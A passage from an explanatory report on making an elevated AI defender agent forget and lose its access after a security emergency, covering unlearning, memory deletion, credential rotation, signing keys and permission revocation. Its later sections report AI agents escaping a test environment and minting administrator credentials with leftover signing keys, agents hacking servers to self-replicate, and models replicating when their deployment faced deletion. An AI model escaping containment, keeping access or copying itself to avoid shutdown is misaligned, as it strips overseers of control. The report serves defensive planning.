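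Replacing a secret works when another value would serve the owner just as well, but much of what a defender reads can't be replaced this way. Customers can't change their dates of birth or medical histories. A company can revise its source code, but someone who knows the old version will still understand most of the new one. It could also rearrange its network, but that could take months and cause outages, and few companies would do it just because their own agent had seen the layout. This kind of information goes out of date only as fast as the business changes for other reasons.

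A list of unpatched flaws falls in between. The agent patched 350 of the 400 servers, so it has a list of the 50 that are still open to the same attack. The list becomes less useful for breaking in with each server that staff patch, and once they finish, it is only a historical record.

Companies tend to be slow to patch known flaws. According to Verizon's 2026 data breach report, as CPO Magazine summarizes it, organizations patched only 26% of the flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers are known to have used. The median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organizations did patch, since they patched fewer than half. At those rates, a list of 200 such flaws would still have 174 open after 43 days and 148 at the end of the study period. The data end in October 2025. Poireault (2026) reports a more recent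 median of 87 days, from the ratings company Moody's, in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. A company that has just been through an intrusion would probably move faster than either median suggests.

An agent's list could be useful to attackers on the day the emergency ends and still be partly useful a year later, because attackers start exploiting flaws early and continue for years as they find unpatched machines. The security firm Mandiant puts the mean time to exploitation at minus seven days, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026), meaning that attacks start, on average, a week before a patch exists. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analyzed 1,656 flaws in the government catalogue and found a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed exploitation. The gap was more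 than a year for 47% of the flaws. The median overstates the delay because the catalogue only began in November 2021, so a flaw from January 2016 has a gap of at least five years, however quickly criminals used it.

Some entries on the list may not have a patch yet, so the company has to wait for the software's maker to release one. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked before the fix was released. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out.

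However, most flaws are never used in a known attack. The figure in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) covers flaws that AI had found by July 2026. Many entries on a defender's list of flaws may be worth little to anyone. The list is probably valuable mainly because it matches flaws to particular machines, which an outsider would have to discover by probing the network.

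That advantage shrinks if a flaw and a tool for detecting it become public, because an agent that never had the grant could then find the vulnerable servers almost as easily. Its chance of success rises toward that of the agent with the list, so the retained gain falls even though the company is in more danger than before. Patching the servers, by contrast, lowers both the gain and the danger.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

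Some flaws are in mathematics that much software depends on, and patching one program does not remove them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed" and are not an immediate threat to the public. They don't affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

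The companies are using both remedies. To contain the knowledge, they have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. To make it worthless, they support the US government's call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Their own switch had been several years away, but they now plan to make it in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. In July, by contrast, Anthropic openly described two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production.

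According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), on December 2 three federal bodies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone described "a significant threat" in a separate notice. Outsiders can't judge which description is more accurate because the algorithms haven't been named.

Secrecy probably won't last in this case. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, and they acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The models worked out the findings themselves, rather than copying them from a file that somebody could restrict access to again, so they might be able to repeat the work. This is presumably why both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

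If the weaknesses affect encryption algorithms, which neither company has said, changing the standards will protect only messages sent after the change. Anyone who recorded earlier traffic could still decrypt it once they learn the method. Broberg and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program publishes an encrypted secret and later publishes the key, so anyone who kept the first message can then read it.

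## Whether an AI can be made to forget

When a human administrator leaves a post, the company can change the passwords and enforce a confidentiality agreement, but it can't erase what the person remembers. An AI agent is different because everything it knows is in its context, its stored memory or its model's weights, and people can delete or replace all three. How well this works depends mostly on how far the information has spread before someone tries to delete it.

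### Ending a run

If the company ends the defender agent's run and discards the record of it, the next run starts with an empty context and the same weights as before. Unless the agent saved notes, it is no more likely to produce the billing password than an agent that never had elevated access. Clearing the context this way takes no special technique and removes everything in it at once.

Removing a single item from a run that continues is much harder. A running agent has more than its transcript. It also has summaries of earlier steps, plans for later ones, and a cache of the calculations that the model made when it first read the text. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, tried several ways of making running agents forget, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

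- Deleting the item from stored memory made no difference. The agents leaked it in 86% to 100% of cases, just as they did when nobody deleted anything.
- Telling the agent to forget the item seemed to work when the researchers asked one question about it. When they asked six different questions, the agent always gave it away.
- Redacting the item where it first appeared stopped the agents from repeating its wording. But in 80% of episodes they still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn, because their own summaries had paraphrased it.

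Yao and colleagues count an item as forgotten only if the agent behaves like a twin that never saw it, which is much the same comparison that defines retained gain. Suppose that a run has $T$ steps and the item enters at step $\tau$. The agent and its twin are identical up to step $\tau-1$, so that part of the run can stay. Every later step came from a model that could read the item, and nobody can certify which of those steps it influenced. The system therefore has to go back to step $\tau-1$ and run the rest again without the item, which takes

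$$T-\tau+1$$

steps. In a run of 600 steps, removing something the agent read at step 550 means repeating 51 steps, while removing something it read at step 20 means repeating 581. In their tests this method worked as well as a full restart and recomputed up to nine times less text.

The proof assumes that the agent has made no lasting changes to the outside world since step $\tau$. A defender agent that has patched 350 servers breaks that assumption. It also read secrets throughout the emergency, so little of the run could be saved. The company could instead restore the run to the step just before the elevation, without repeating any later steps. The agent would then lose everything from those six hours, including its reason for taking the database offline. Staff would need a log of the emergency where the agent cannot read it.

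### Agreements that rely on forgetting

Some economists see an opportunity in agents that can forget. Kenneth Arrow described the problem they start from, which is that buyers of information want to see it before they pay, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to buy it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market in which AI agents shop on behalf of buyers. Sellers show these agents whole documents. An agent buys the ones worth their price, and the market erases the rest from the agent's memory. With GPT-4, agents that could inspect the documents bought the best passage and nothing else about 17% more often than agents that saw only titles.

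This arrangement assumes that the market controls the buyers' agents. The simulation erased rejected documents, so the experiments provide little evidence about a buyer who tries to keep a copy. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) raises the separate objection that a buyer's agent may lack other facts the buyer knows that affect the document's value, so it can still misjudge the purchase.

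*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing trust in the market with trust in hardware. An inventor and an investor each send an agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. If the agents agree, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets paid. If they don't, the environment deletes the session. Suppose the inventor could realize 40% of the invention's value alone. Without the sealed environment, the inventor reveals nothing and gets that 40%. With it, the standard bargaining solution gives the inventor 70%.

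Stephenson and colleagues accept that people sometimes break such hardware. They propose splitting the secret among several hardware providers so that $k$ of them would have to collude to read it. If $p$ is the chance of catching any one provider and $C$ is the penalty, they put the most valuable secret that this protects at

$$\Phi=\frac{k\,\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

With $p=0.5$ and a penalty of \$1 million, the formula implies that one provider protects a secret worth \$1 million and three protect one worth \$21 million. This holds if catching one provider exposes the whole group. But the inequality behind the formula assumes that colluders pay only if all $k$ are caught, and on that reading three providers would protect a secret worth only about \$430,000. Neither version covers an outside intruder who doesn't expect to pay a penalty.

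Forgetting can benefit the one who forgets. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe a shopkeeper who sees the same customer on two days and knows only that the most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will raise the price after a sale. The customer expects this and is less willing to buy on the first day, so the shopkeeper earns an average of 0.45 over the two days. A shopkeeper who is known to forget can charge 0.5 each day and earns an average of 0.5 over the same period.

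Schlegel and Sun warn that a software agent could keep a hidden copy of the information unless the technology prevents it, and they cite known attacks on trusted hardware. For simplicity, their model assumes that a player who forgets something never learns it again. A company can't assume this about its defender agent if a supplier still has the network diagram.

The other side also has to believe that the deletion happens. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the models had no protection and 0.45 when the prompt merely said they were in a sealed environment. A successful hardware check raised it only to 0.47, and three of the ten models disclosed less after it. A failed check cut the average to 0.09. Bottazzi and Park simulated both the hardware and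 the checks, so these figures show how the models react to evidence, not how safe the hardware is.

These schemes depend on very little information leaving the sealed environment when a deal fails. A defender agent has to act on 400 servers and write to other people, and any of those actions could leak information. Sealing might still suit a narrow part of the job, such as a short-lived run that reads the 60 stored secrets, looks for signs that the attacker had used them, and outputs only a list of the ones to replace.

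### Stored memory that keeps revoked facts

Many agents use a memory product that saves facts and returns the ones most similar to the current question. When a fact changes, some of these products mark the old version as invalid but keep it, which helps auditors see what the agent had stored at an earlier date. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether marking a fact as invalid stops an agent from using it.

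They tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. Eight of their nine scenarios pair an old rule that permits something harmful with a new rule that forbids it. In one, the old rule lets staff send personal data to outside vendors. The ninth has a stored instruction to grant someone access. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok-4, answered an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action, ten times per scenario.

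The researchers wrote both rules directly into memory and marked the old one as revoked. Two configurations still returned the old rule in all 81 combinations of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. The table pools the two configurations' results under the six defense conditions.

| Defense | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Prompt tells the agent to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
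| A check blocks actions that conflict with current policy | 18.1% |
| Memory system filters out facts marked as revoked | 0% |
| Filter and prompt together | 0% |
| The researchers' guard | 0% |

The prompt helped little because nothing in the retrieved text showed which rule was outdated. The researchers gave the check on actions the text of the revoked rules, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

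The 43.1% figure covers only cases in which an old rule reached the agent, so it isn't a failure rate for memory products in general. Graphiti returned revoked facts by default, but mem0 did so only after the researchers turned off its normal filter. The figure also varied from 15% to 60% between models, and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

The filter works only if the system has marked the old fact and lets other software see the mark. To test this, Shen and colleagues also gave the systems plain text describing the rule change. Langmem, cognee and mem0 marked the old rule in none of the nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. Zep doesn't show its marks to the application, so no filter can use them.

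Shen and colleagues propose a guard for such cases. It sits between the agent and the memory system and first removes any fact with a visible revocation mark. It then looks for pairs of contradictory facts and withholds the older one. If it can't determine which is older, it passes on both and reports the conflict. An earlier version instead relied on the order of the search results to determine which was older. On a system that gave no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%.

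With plain text, the guard eliminated unsafe actions on mem0, where the filter had let a few through. On Zep, it caught only 4 of 14 revoked facts and reduced unsafe actions from 364 to 315 out of 810. It did slightly worse than no defense on Graphiti and cognee, partly because it sometimes withheld facts that were still current.

The defender agent could have the same problem. Suppose somebody told it during the emergency that it could restart production servers without approval, and it saved this as a fact. In the seventh hour the servers would reject its own commands, but an operator who trusts the agent might restart a server at its request. Filtering the old rule out of search results would prevent this. Filtering wouldn't be enough for the billing password, which would still be in the memory system, where a different query or a change of settings could bring it back.

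### Copies in summaries, indexes and skills

Deleting the original record may not be enough either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in chat histories, let a memory system summarize them, and then deleted the codes from the original text. An agent that used the summaries revealed the code in 21% of cases both before and after the deletion. The rate was this low only because most summaries had left the code out. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text reduced the rate to zero, as did deleting the code from every copy or replacing it with a redaction mark.

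This deletion test used only 50 histories. It searched for a random code, which, like a password, is easy to find because its characters are always the same. A network's layout is harder to find because a summary can describe it in many ways, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss a paraphrase.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own work, explains why deleting a record has to include the other forms its information has taken. A summary can keep a fact but drop its source, so nobody can tell it came from the deleted record. A search index contains separate entries computed from the text, and these may remain after someone deletes the text. A skill, which is a reusable procedure the agent has written from past experience, can preserve what the agent learned without mentioning the original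 event. For example, the defender agent might turn its notes on one repair into a script that contains the address of the payroll server.

Evidence on skills comes mainly from research on attacks. The survey cites SkillJack, a study in which agents wrote harmful skills based on planted records. After the researchers deleted those records, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded. In another study, EVOMAL, agents used existing skills as templates for new ones. Five rounds after the researchers removed eight planted skills, agents running on one model still reproduced the planted pattern in 68% of tasks. With two other models, the pattern disappeared immediately. A harmless skill that contains confidential details could presumably outlast its source in the same way.

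Existing deletion tools make an agent forget only partially. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common approach makes old memories gradually less likely to appear, so the right query can still retrieve them. Other tools let a user delete a visible record but leave summaries of it in place. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a more thorough system, which blocks the deleted memory from search results and then uses a graph to trace everything derived from it. If a summary also draws on other memories, the system keeps it and either marks it as outdated or reduces its count of sources. Neither step removes the deleted fact from the summary's text, so the summary still has to be rewritten.

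Conclusions are harder to trace than copies. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), a benchmark of deletion requests, includes requests to forget facts that the user never stated. In one case, the user asks the agent to forget how long they have lived in their home, which the agent has worked out from other details. The agent has to delete those details as well as the answer, because it could use them to work out the answer again. For the same reason, making the defender agent forget which server holds the master backup means deleting the server's name and the clues about its rack and operating system.

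The company should trace these links before it deletes anything. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend isolating the suspect records and saving their history first, because deletion can destroy the evidence that connects them to their copies. Even then, the company can confirm the deletion only of copies it has found. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists as an open question how reliably memory systems extend a deletion to the facts derived from the deleted record.

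### How a run can enter the weights

Reading a file doesn't change the weights of an agent's model, but somebody may later train a model on the record of the run. Such records are attractive training data because they show an agent working through a real task. A developer might train the model to imitate the successful runs, or score every run and reinforce the steps that led to high scores. A model provider could do the same if its contract allows it.

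Developers often train the model to predict only the text that the agent wrote, leaving out what its tools returned. This would exclude a configuration file that the agent only read, but not a password that it typed into a command. The model may not memorize a password that it sees only once in training, but the company would find it hard to be sure.

The most reliable remedy is to go back to a copy of the weights from before that training, because those weights never contained the information. This is especially easy if the developer trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be detached from the model. The company also loses whatever else the model learned from that training. It must check that nobody has merged the adapter into another model or trained a model on output produced with it.

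### Machine unlearning

If going back is impractical, developers can try machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Early work aimed for an exact result by dividing the training data into parts, so that developers could retrain only on the part affected by a deletion. Most methods for large language models are approximate. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), they usually train the model further on the data it should forget. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step, which makes the model less likely to produce that text.

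Recent methods can look almost perfect at first. *BLADE* (2026) tests a new method on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn facts about fictitious authors and then have to forget some of them. In one test on a model with 3 billion parameters, an AI judge scored how much of the forgotten information still came through, from 0 to 2. BLADE scored 0.01, the next best method, PDU, scored 0.615, and several others scored above 1.5. After BLADE was applied, the model kept nearly all of its other knowledge.

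The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on the forgotten data for one pass. Both BLADE and PDU performed worse at forgetting afterward, meaning that some of the forgotten knowledge came back. This test is harsh and doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge was still in the weights, because even a model that had never seen the data would learn something from it. Comparing how quickly the unlearned model and a model never trained on the data learn it would give better evidence.

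Unlearned knowledge can also return when a model is later trained on data that looks harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes this largely to syntax, so a developer who screens new training data only by topic could miss the risk. The paper describes current unlearning methods as fragile. Researchers were still proposing new methods to address the problem in May 2026, when *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* appeared.

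The models in the BLADE tests are far smaller than the ones a company would probably use for defense, and the facts about invented authors used in the tests are neater than six hours of server logs. Still, based on these results, a company has little reason to treat unlearning as deletion. Unlearning may well make accidental disclosure less likely, but the defender agent's model could regain the information the next time somebody updates it for an unrelated purpose, and people might not notice.

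### When forgetting is real

The company can make its defender agent forget the emergency if nobody trains a model on the run, the agent hasn't sent its notes anywhere the company can't reach, and staff can trace every record derived from what the agent read. The company has to arrange most of this before the emergency begins. A contract can forbid the model's provider to train on the run, but the company can't inspect the provider's weights to check that it complied. The memory system has to record the source of each summary and skill as the agent creates it, since the wording alone may not reveal the source later. If the agent sent the supplier a network diagram, wiping the company's own systems won't remove the supplier's copy.

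To check the result, the company could give the same tasks, such as logging in to billing or naming the backup server, to the wiped agent and to a copy that never had elevated access, and see whether the wiped agent does better. The company should test each task in several ways, because the agents that Yao and colleagues simply told to forget passed a test with only one question.

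## Credentials, accounts and running processes

Even if the company erases all of its defender agent's memory of the emergency, the two service accounts can still log in and the scan still runs on schedule, because they are in the company's systems rather than in the agent. Tokens the agent obtained may also still work for any program that has a copy. The staff who clean up afterward have to find each remaining account, process and token and work out which ones can create more.

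### Copied passwords and tokens

Many systems use bearer tokens, which authorize whoever presents them. Bucci and colleagues note that this makes access decisions fast but also makes a leaked copy work as well as the original. They describe a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the member can't shut the friend out without changing it, and the club can't tell which of them came in. They call this impersonation. With delegation, the friend would instead get a separate permission that the member could revoke and the club could trace.

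If an agent copied the billing program's password while it had elevated access, it can still use that password after the access is revoked. The company can't block the agent's use of the password without also blocking the billing program, and the billing system's log would show the program's name whichever of them logged in. The solution is rotation, which means replacing a credential so that copies of the old one stop working. Every program that uses the old password then needs the new one at about the same time, or it stops working too. The company has to revoke the agent's access before rotating credentials, because an agent that can still read the store of secrets could read the new ones.

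### How long an issued credential lasts

Withdrawing a role stops the agent from starting new sessions but may not end existing ones. Suppose the emergency lasts from noon to 6 p.m. and the agent obtains several credentials shortly before the end. The table applies the lifetimes in AWS's and Microsoft's documentation to this example.

| Credential | Obtained | Expires | What can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
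| AWS role session with a 12-hour limit | 5:50 p.m. | 5:50 a.m. | A rule that denies the role's existing sessions |
| Ordinary Microsoft access token | 5:55 p.m. | 6:55 p.m. | Nothing |
| Microsoft access token with continuous access evaluation | 5:55 p.m. | As late as 9:55 p.m. the next day | A critical event, such as an administrator revoking the account's refresh tokens |
| An application's own session token | 5:55 p.m. | Depends on the application | Action in the application itself |
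| Copied billing password | 2 p.m. | Never | Rotation |

The 28-hour token may be the first of the three cloud tokens to stop working, although it looks like the riskiest. Microsoft allows the longer lifetime because critical events, rather than expiry, are supposed to end these sessions. If nobody triggers such an event, the agent has more than a day of extra access.

Applications with their own session tokens can follow changes in Entra ID and end the sessions of disabled accounts. According to Microsoft, the delay depends on how often the application synchronizes with Entra ID, and Microsoft's own synchronization service typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes. AWS describes rules that cut off only particular users' sessions, so a company could stop its agent while human responders kept using the same role.

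### Keys that issue new credentials

A signing key is more dangerous than the credentials in the table, which only grant access, because its holder can create new credentials. Identity providers sign their tokens with such a key, so anyone with a copy can forge a correctly signed token for any account, with any start and end time.

The reliable way to stop someone who holds the signing key from forging tokens is to make every system stop trusting that key. In practice this means replacing it, because the company still needs to sign genuine tokens. Revoking forged tokens one at a time doesn't help, because the holder can make more. Rejecting every token issued before a certain time doesn't help either, because the holder chooses the issue time. An application would catch a forged token if it looked up every session in a central record, but many applications check only the signature.

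The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) describes how a group of spies used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organizations and in 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the retirement. It invalidated the key on June 24, 2023, and within three days had also cleared stored data in other systems so that credentials made with the key no longer worked. The group almost immediately began sending phishing emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which Microsoft took as a sign that these steps had worked.

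Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. So a company can end this kind of access without knowing how somebody copied the old key, but then it can't be sure that the same method wouldn't work on the new one.

Replacing a key is also more disruptive than changing a password. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) covers Microsoft software that lets a company's staff use one login for many services. Administrators create new signing certificates, register them with Entra ID, remove the old ones and check that they are gone. They must also ensure that every partner relying on the signatures has the new certificate, and some services may fail until every partner has it. These certificates typically last a year, so waiting for the old one to expire is a poor alternative.

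CISA advises administrators to issue new certificates before revoking Microsoft 365 refresh tokens. Otherwise, someone with the old key could log in again and get new refresh tokens.

AI agents have already used a leftover signing key. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI reports that agents in a later test, running on a different model, found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store. They used it to issue themselves a new administrator credential. They could make new credentials whenever they needed them, so they didn't have to keep any program running on the target.

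The defender agent's company should therefore check whether any of the 60 secrets the agent read are signing keys, and replace those first. Administrator accounts that can create other accounts deserve the same priority, because they can also be used to create new credentials.

### Onward grants

The defender agent could also have passed its permissions on to others. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, designed a way to undo this for System R, an IBM database whose users could grant one another permissions and let recipients pass them on. They required that revoking a grant leave the permission records exactly as if the grant had never happened. The definition of retained gain uses the same comparison, but theirs covers only permissions.

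In their example, users A, B and C each give X some permissions on an employee table, and X gives permissions to Y. Each grant has a number that shows when it was made.

| Time | Grant | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A to X | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | B to X | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | X to Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | C to X | Yes | No | Yes |

At time 35, B revokes everything it gave X. The system then works through the consequences:

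1. X still has permission to read (from A and C), insert (from A) and delete (from C), so X loses nothing.
2. X's grants to Y took place at time 25. A had given X permission to read and insert at time 15, so Y keeps both.
3. X's only remaining permission to delete dates from time 30. Without B's grant, X couldn't have given Y that permission at time 25, so Y loses it.

Under a simpler rule that let an account keep its onward grants if it still had the permission from somebody else, two accounts could keep a revoked permission by granting it to each other. Suppose A gives X a permission at time 5, X gives it to Y at time 10, Y gives it back to X at time 15, and X gives it to Z at time 20. When A revokes its grant, X still seems to have the permission from Y. Griffiths and Wade's procedure first removes X's grant to Y, because X has no remaining source from before time 10. Y then has no source,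 so the procedure removes Y's grant to X, and then X's grant to Z.

A permission that comes from independent sources can also survive a revocation meant to remove it. Suppose A gives X a permission so that X can pass it to Y, and A expects Y to lose it when A revokes it. If B gave X the same permission before X passed it on, Y keeps it. A can't predict this, because A can't see X's other permissions. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label grants. If A's grant and X's grant to Y share a label, Y loses the permission when A revokes it, even if B gave X the same permission. A company could label all its emergency grants this way, provided that the label carries over to whatever the agent passes on.

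The procedure can remove only what the system has recorded. Griffiths and Wade assume that nobody uses another person's login, and they don't try to stop authorized users from copying data to places where others can read it. Many systems also fail to record who requested a grant. Bucci and colleagues describe a Linux computer on which Bob asks Alice to give Carol access to a file. The log records Alice's change but not Bob's request. If the defender agent had asked an administrator to create an account, the records likewise wouldn't link the account to the agent, and the account would survive a recursive revocation.

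### How far a revocation should reach

It isn't always right to revoke every permission that an account has granted to others. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added a kind of revocation that leaves those permissions in place. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain when each kind is useful. The permissions that an employee gave colleagues should usually stay if the employee moves to another job, but should probably be revoked if the employee abused the access.

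Cramer and Casini build on Hagström and colleagues' 2001 classification, which uses three yes-or-no questions to distinguish eight kinds of revocation.

| Question | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the account also lose the permission if others had granted it too? | Weak | Strong |
| Do the people to whom the account passed the permission lose it as well? | Local | Global |
| Does a ban remain that overrides new grants? | Delete | Negative |

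Griffiths and Wade's revocation is weak and global, and it deletes the grant rather than imposing a lasting ban. A strong revocation in this classification also removes grants made by other people, but only if their right to make those grants depended on the person revoking. After an emergency, a company would normally want a global revocation, and a strong one if several administrators had granted the agent rights. A lasting ban would also stop a hurried colleague from restoring the rights a day later, but somebody would have to remember to lift it at the start of the next emergency.

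Cramer and Casini find cases where this framework gives the wrong result. Suppose A has given the same permission to B and C. A is about to make a strong, global revocation against B, and B is about to pass the permission to C. If A acts first, C is unaffected, but if B acts first, C loses the permission, including the grant that came directly from A. A few seconds can decide the outcome, which is a particular problem when one party is a fast program.

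Cramer and Casini also consider an account that has the right to revoke other people's permissions and later turns out to be untrustworthy. Taking away that right doesn't restore the permissions the account deleted. They propose that strong revocations use bans instead of deletions, so that the bans lapse when the account that imposed them loses the right to impose them.

The company could find it useful for the defender agent's bans to lapse at 6 p.m., since the agent may have locked several people out during the intrusion. But the attacker may have controlled some of the locked accounts, in which case lifting every ban would let the attacker back in. Staff therefore need to review the agent's revocations before they revoke the agent's own rights.

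### Scheduled jobs and sub-agents

A running program may continue after its permission ends. The database System R checks a user's permission for a table once per transaction (a group of commands that it treats as a unit). If somebody revokes the permission partway through, the user keeps it until the transaction ends. That delay may be harmless for a short transaction, but under the same rule, a scan of 400 servers could keep its access for hours.

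A scheduled job also starts again after it stops. If it runs under the agent's own account, revocation makes it fail, but its schedule entry stays, and the job will work again the next time the company elevates the agent. If it runs under a service account, revoking the agent's rights may not affect it. Either way, staff have to stop the program if it is running, delete the schedule entry, and deal with the account separately.

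To work on 400 servers at once, a defender agent might also start sub-agents, each handling part of the task. If they all use their parent's credential, one revocation cuts them all off, but staff can't tell from the logs which of them did what. If each has its own credential, staff can trace and revoke them individually, but have to find them all. Bucci and colleagues favor separate credentials, though they warn that agents sometimes run for only seconds and many may be gone before a log entry exists. They advise against forbidding agents to delegate, because agents then tend to share credentials instead.

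Ending a parent agent's run doesn't clear any secrets it passed to sub-agents, because each sub-agent has its own context. A sub-agent that has already finished may also have created accounts or scheduled jobs.

### Copies of the agent

An agent may also leave a copy of itself, and how staff can stop it depends on where the model runs. According to *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent built on an openly available model has to copy the model's weights as well as its software. An agent built on a closed model copies only its software and settings, and the copy still sends its requests to the model's provider. If the company rents its model, it can therefore stop such copies by revoking the credential they use with the provider, but this does not stop a copy that has its own weights.

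Until recently, models could do only parts of this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in tests from the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines running those copies.

In May 2026, the research group Palisade showed that AI agents could, when instructed, break into a deliberately vulnerable test server and install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open model, Qwen3.5. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights. The paper's percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs.

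| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 33% |

The copies could make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt and spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues contrast this speed with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion. They also point out that defenders have to disable every copy to contain such an agent.

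These tests were easier than attacking a real network. Each server had one simple flaw and no defenses, the researchers told the agent which server to attack, and the server had the expensive processors that a large model needs. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But developers have since released stronger models, so the success rates probably understate what the best models can do now.

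Smaller models would need less hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that freely available models may be months away from spreading across devices such as smart TVs. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole replication process in Anthropic's simplified tests, which left out some security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters struggled to do so. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying such a replicator would be "challenging to shut down".

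An agent that can replicate may not do so unprompted. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. They also report that more than half of the models in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* tried to replicate when under operational pressure with access to a cluster of machines. In one of that paper's scenarios, the agent notices that its deployment is due for deletion, and it succeeds if it starts a separate deployment with at least three copies. A defender agent about to lose its access is in a loosely similar position. It could also start copies for a harmless reason, such as finishing the patching sooner.

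### Why responders rebuild

After an intrusion, responders usually list the accounts, programs and credentials the intruder left and then remove them. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) introduces a web application that helps with this. It assembles a plan from a database of countermeasures to match the techniques responders have seen the intruder use, so the plan can't cover techniques nobody has noticed.

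A list of known leftovers can't prove that nothing else remains. If there are ten leftovers and staff have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they find all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If the one they miss is a signing key or an administrator account, its holder can recreate the other nine. Staff can't count on a program to determine whether an account could regain a right, because no algorithm can decide this in general.

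In practice, logs are incomplete too. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the 2023 email intrusion may have begun before the date Microsoft published, since Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The State Department noticed the intrusion in a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. By June 19, it had identified six email accounts the intruders had entered. They entered six more between June 21 and 24, and the department discovered a thirteenth when it analyzed a seized server.

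Responders therefore often rebuild a system, which means wiping it and reinstalling it from a source that the intruder couldn't have changed. This removes even the leftovers that nobody has found, as long as they are on the rebuilt machines. After the July incident, OpenAI removed the footholds it knew about, including 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster.

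Rebuilding a machine doesn't remove what the agent kept elsewhere. A password the agent copied still works on a new server if staff reuse it there. Restoring an old backup can bring back a scheduled job or a retired key, and CISA advises against using backup certificates stored on the affected login servers. Rebuilding the company's own machines also won't remove a copy of the agent running on a supplier's machine.

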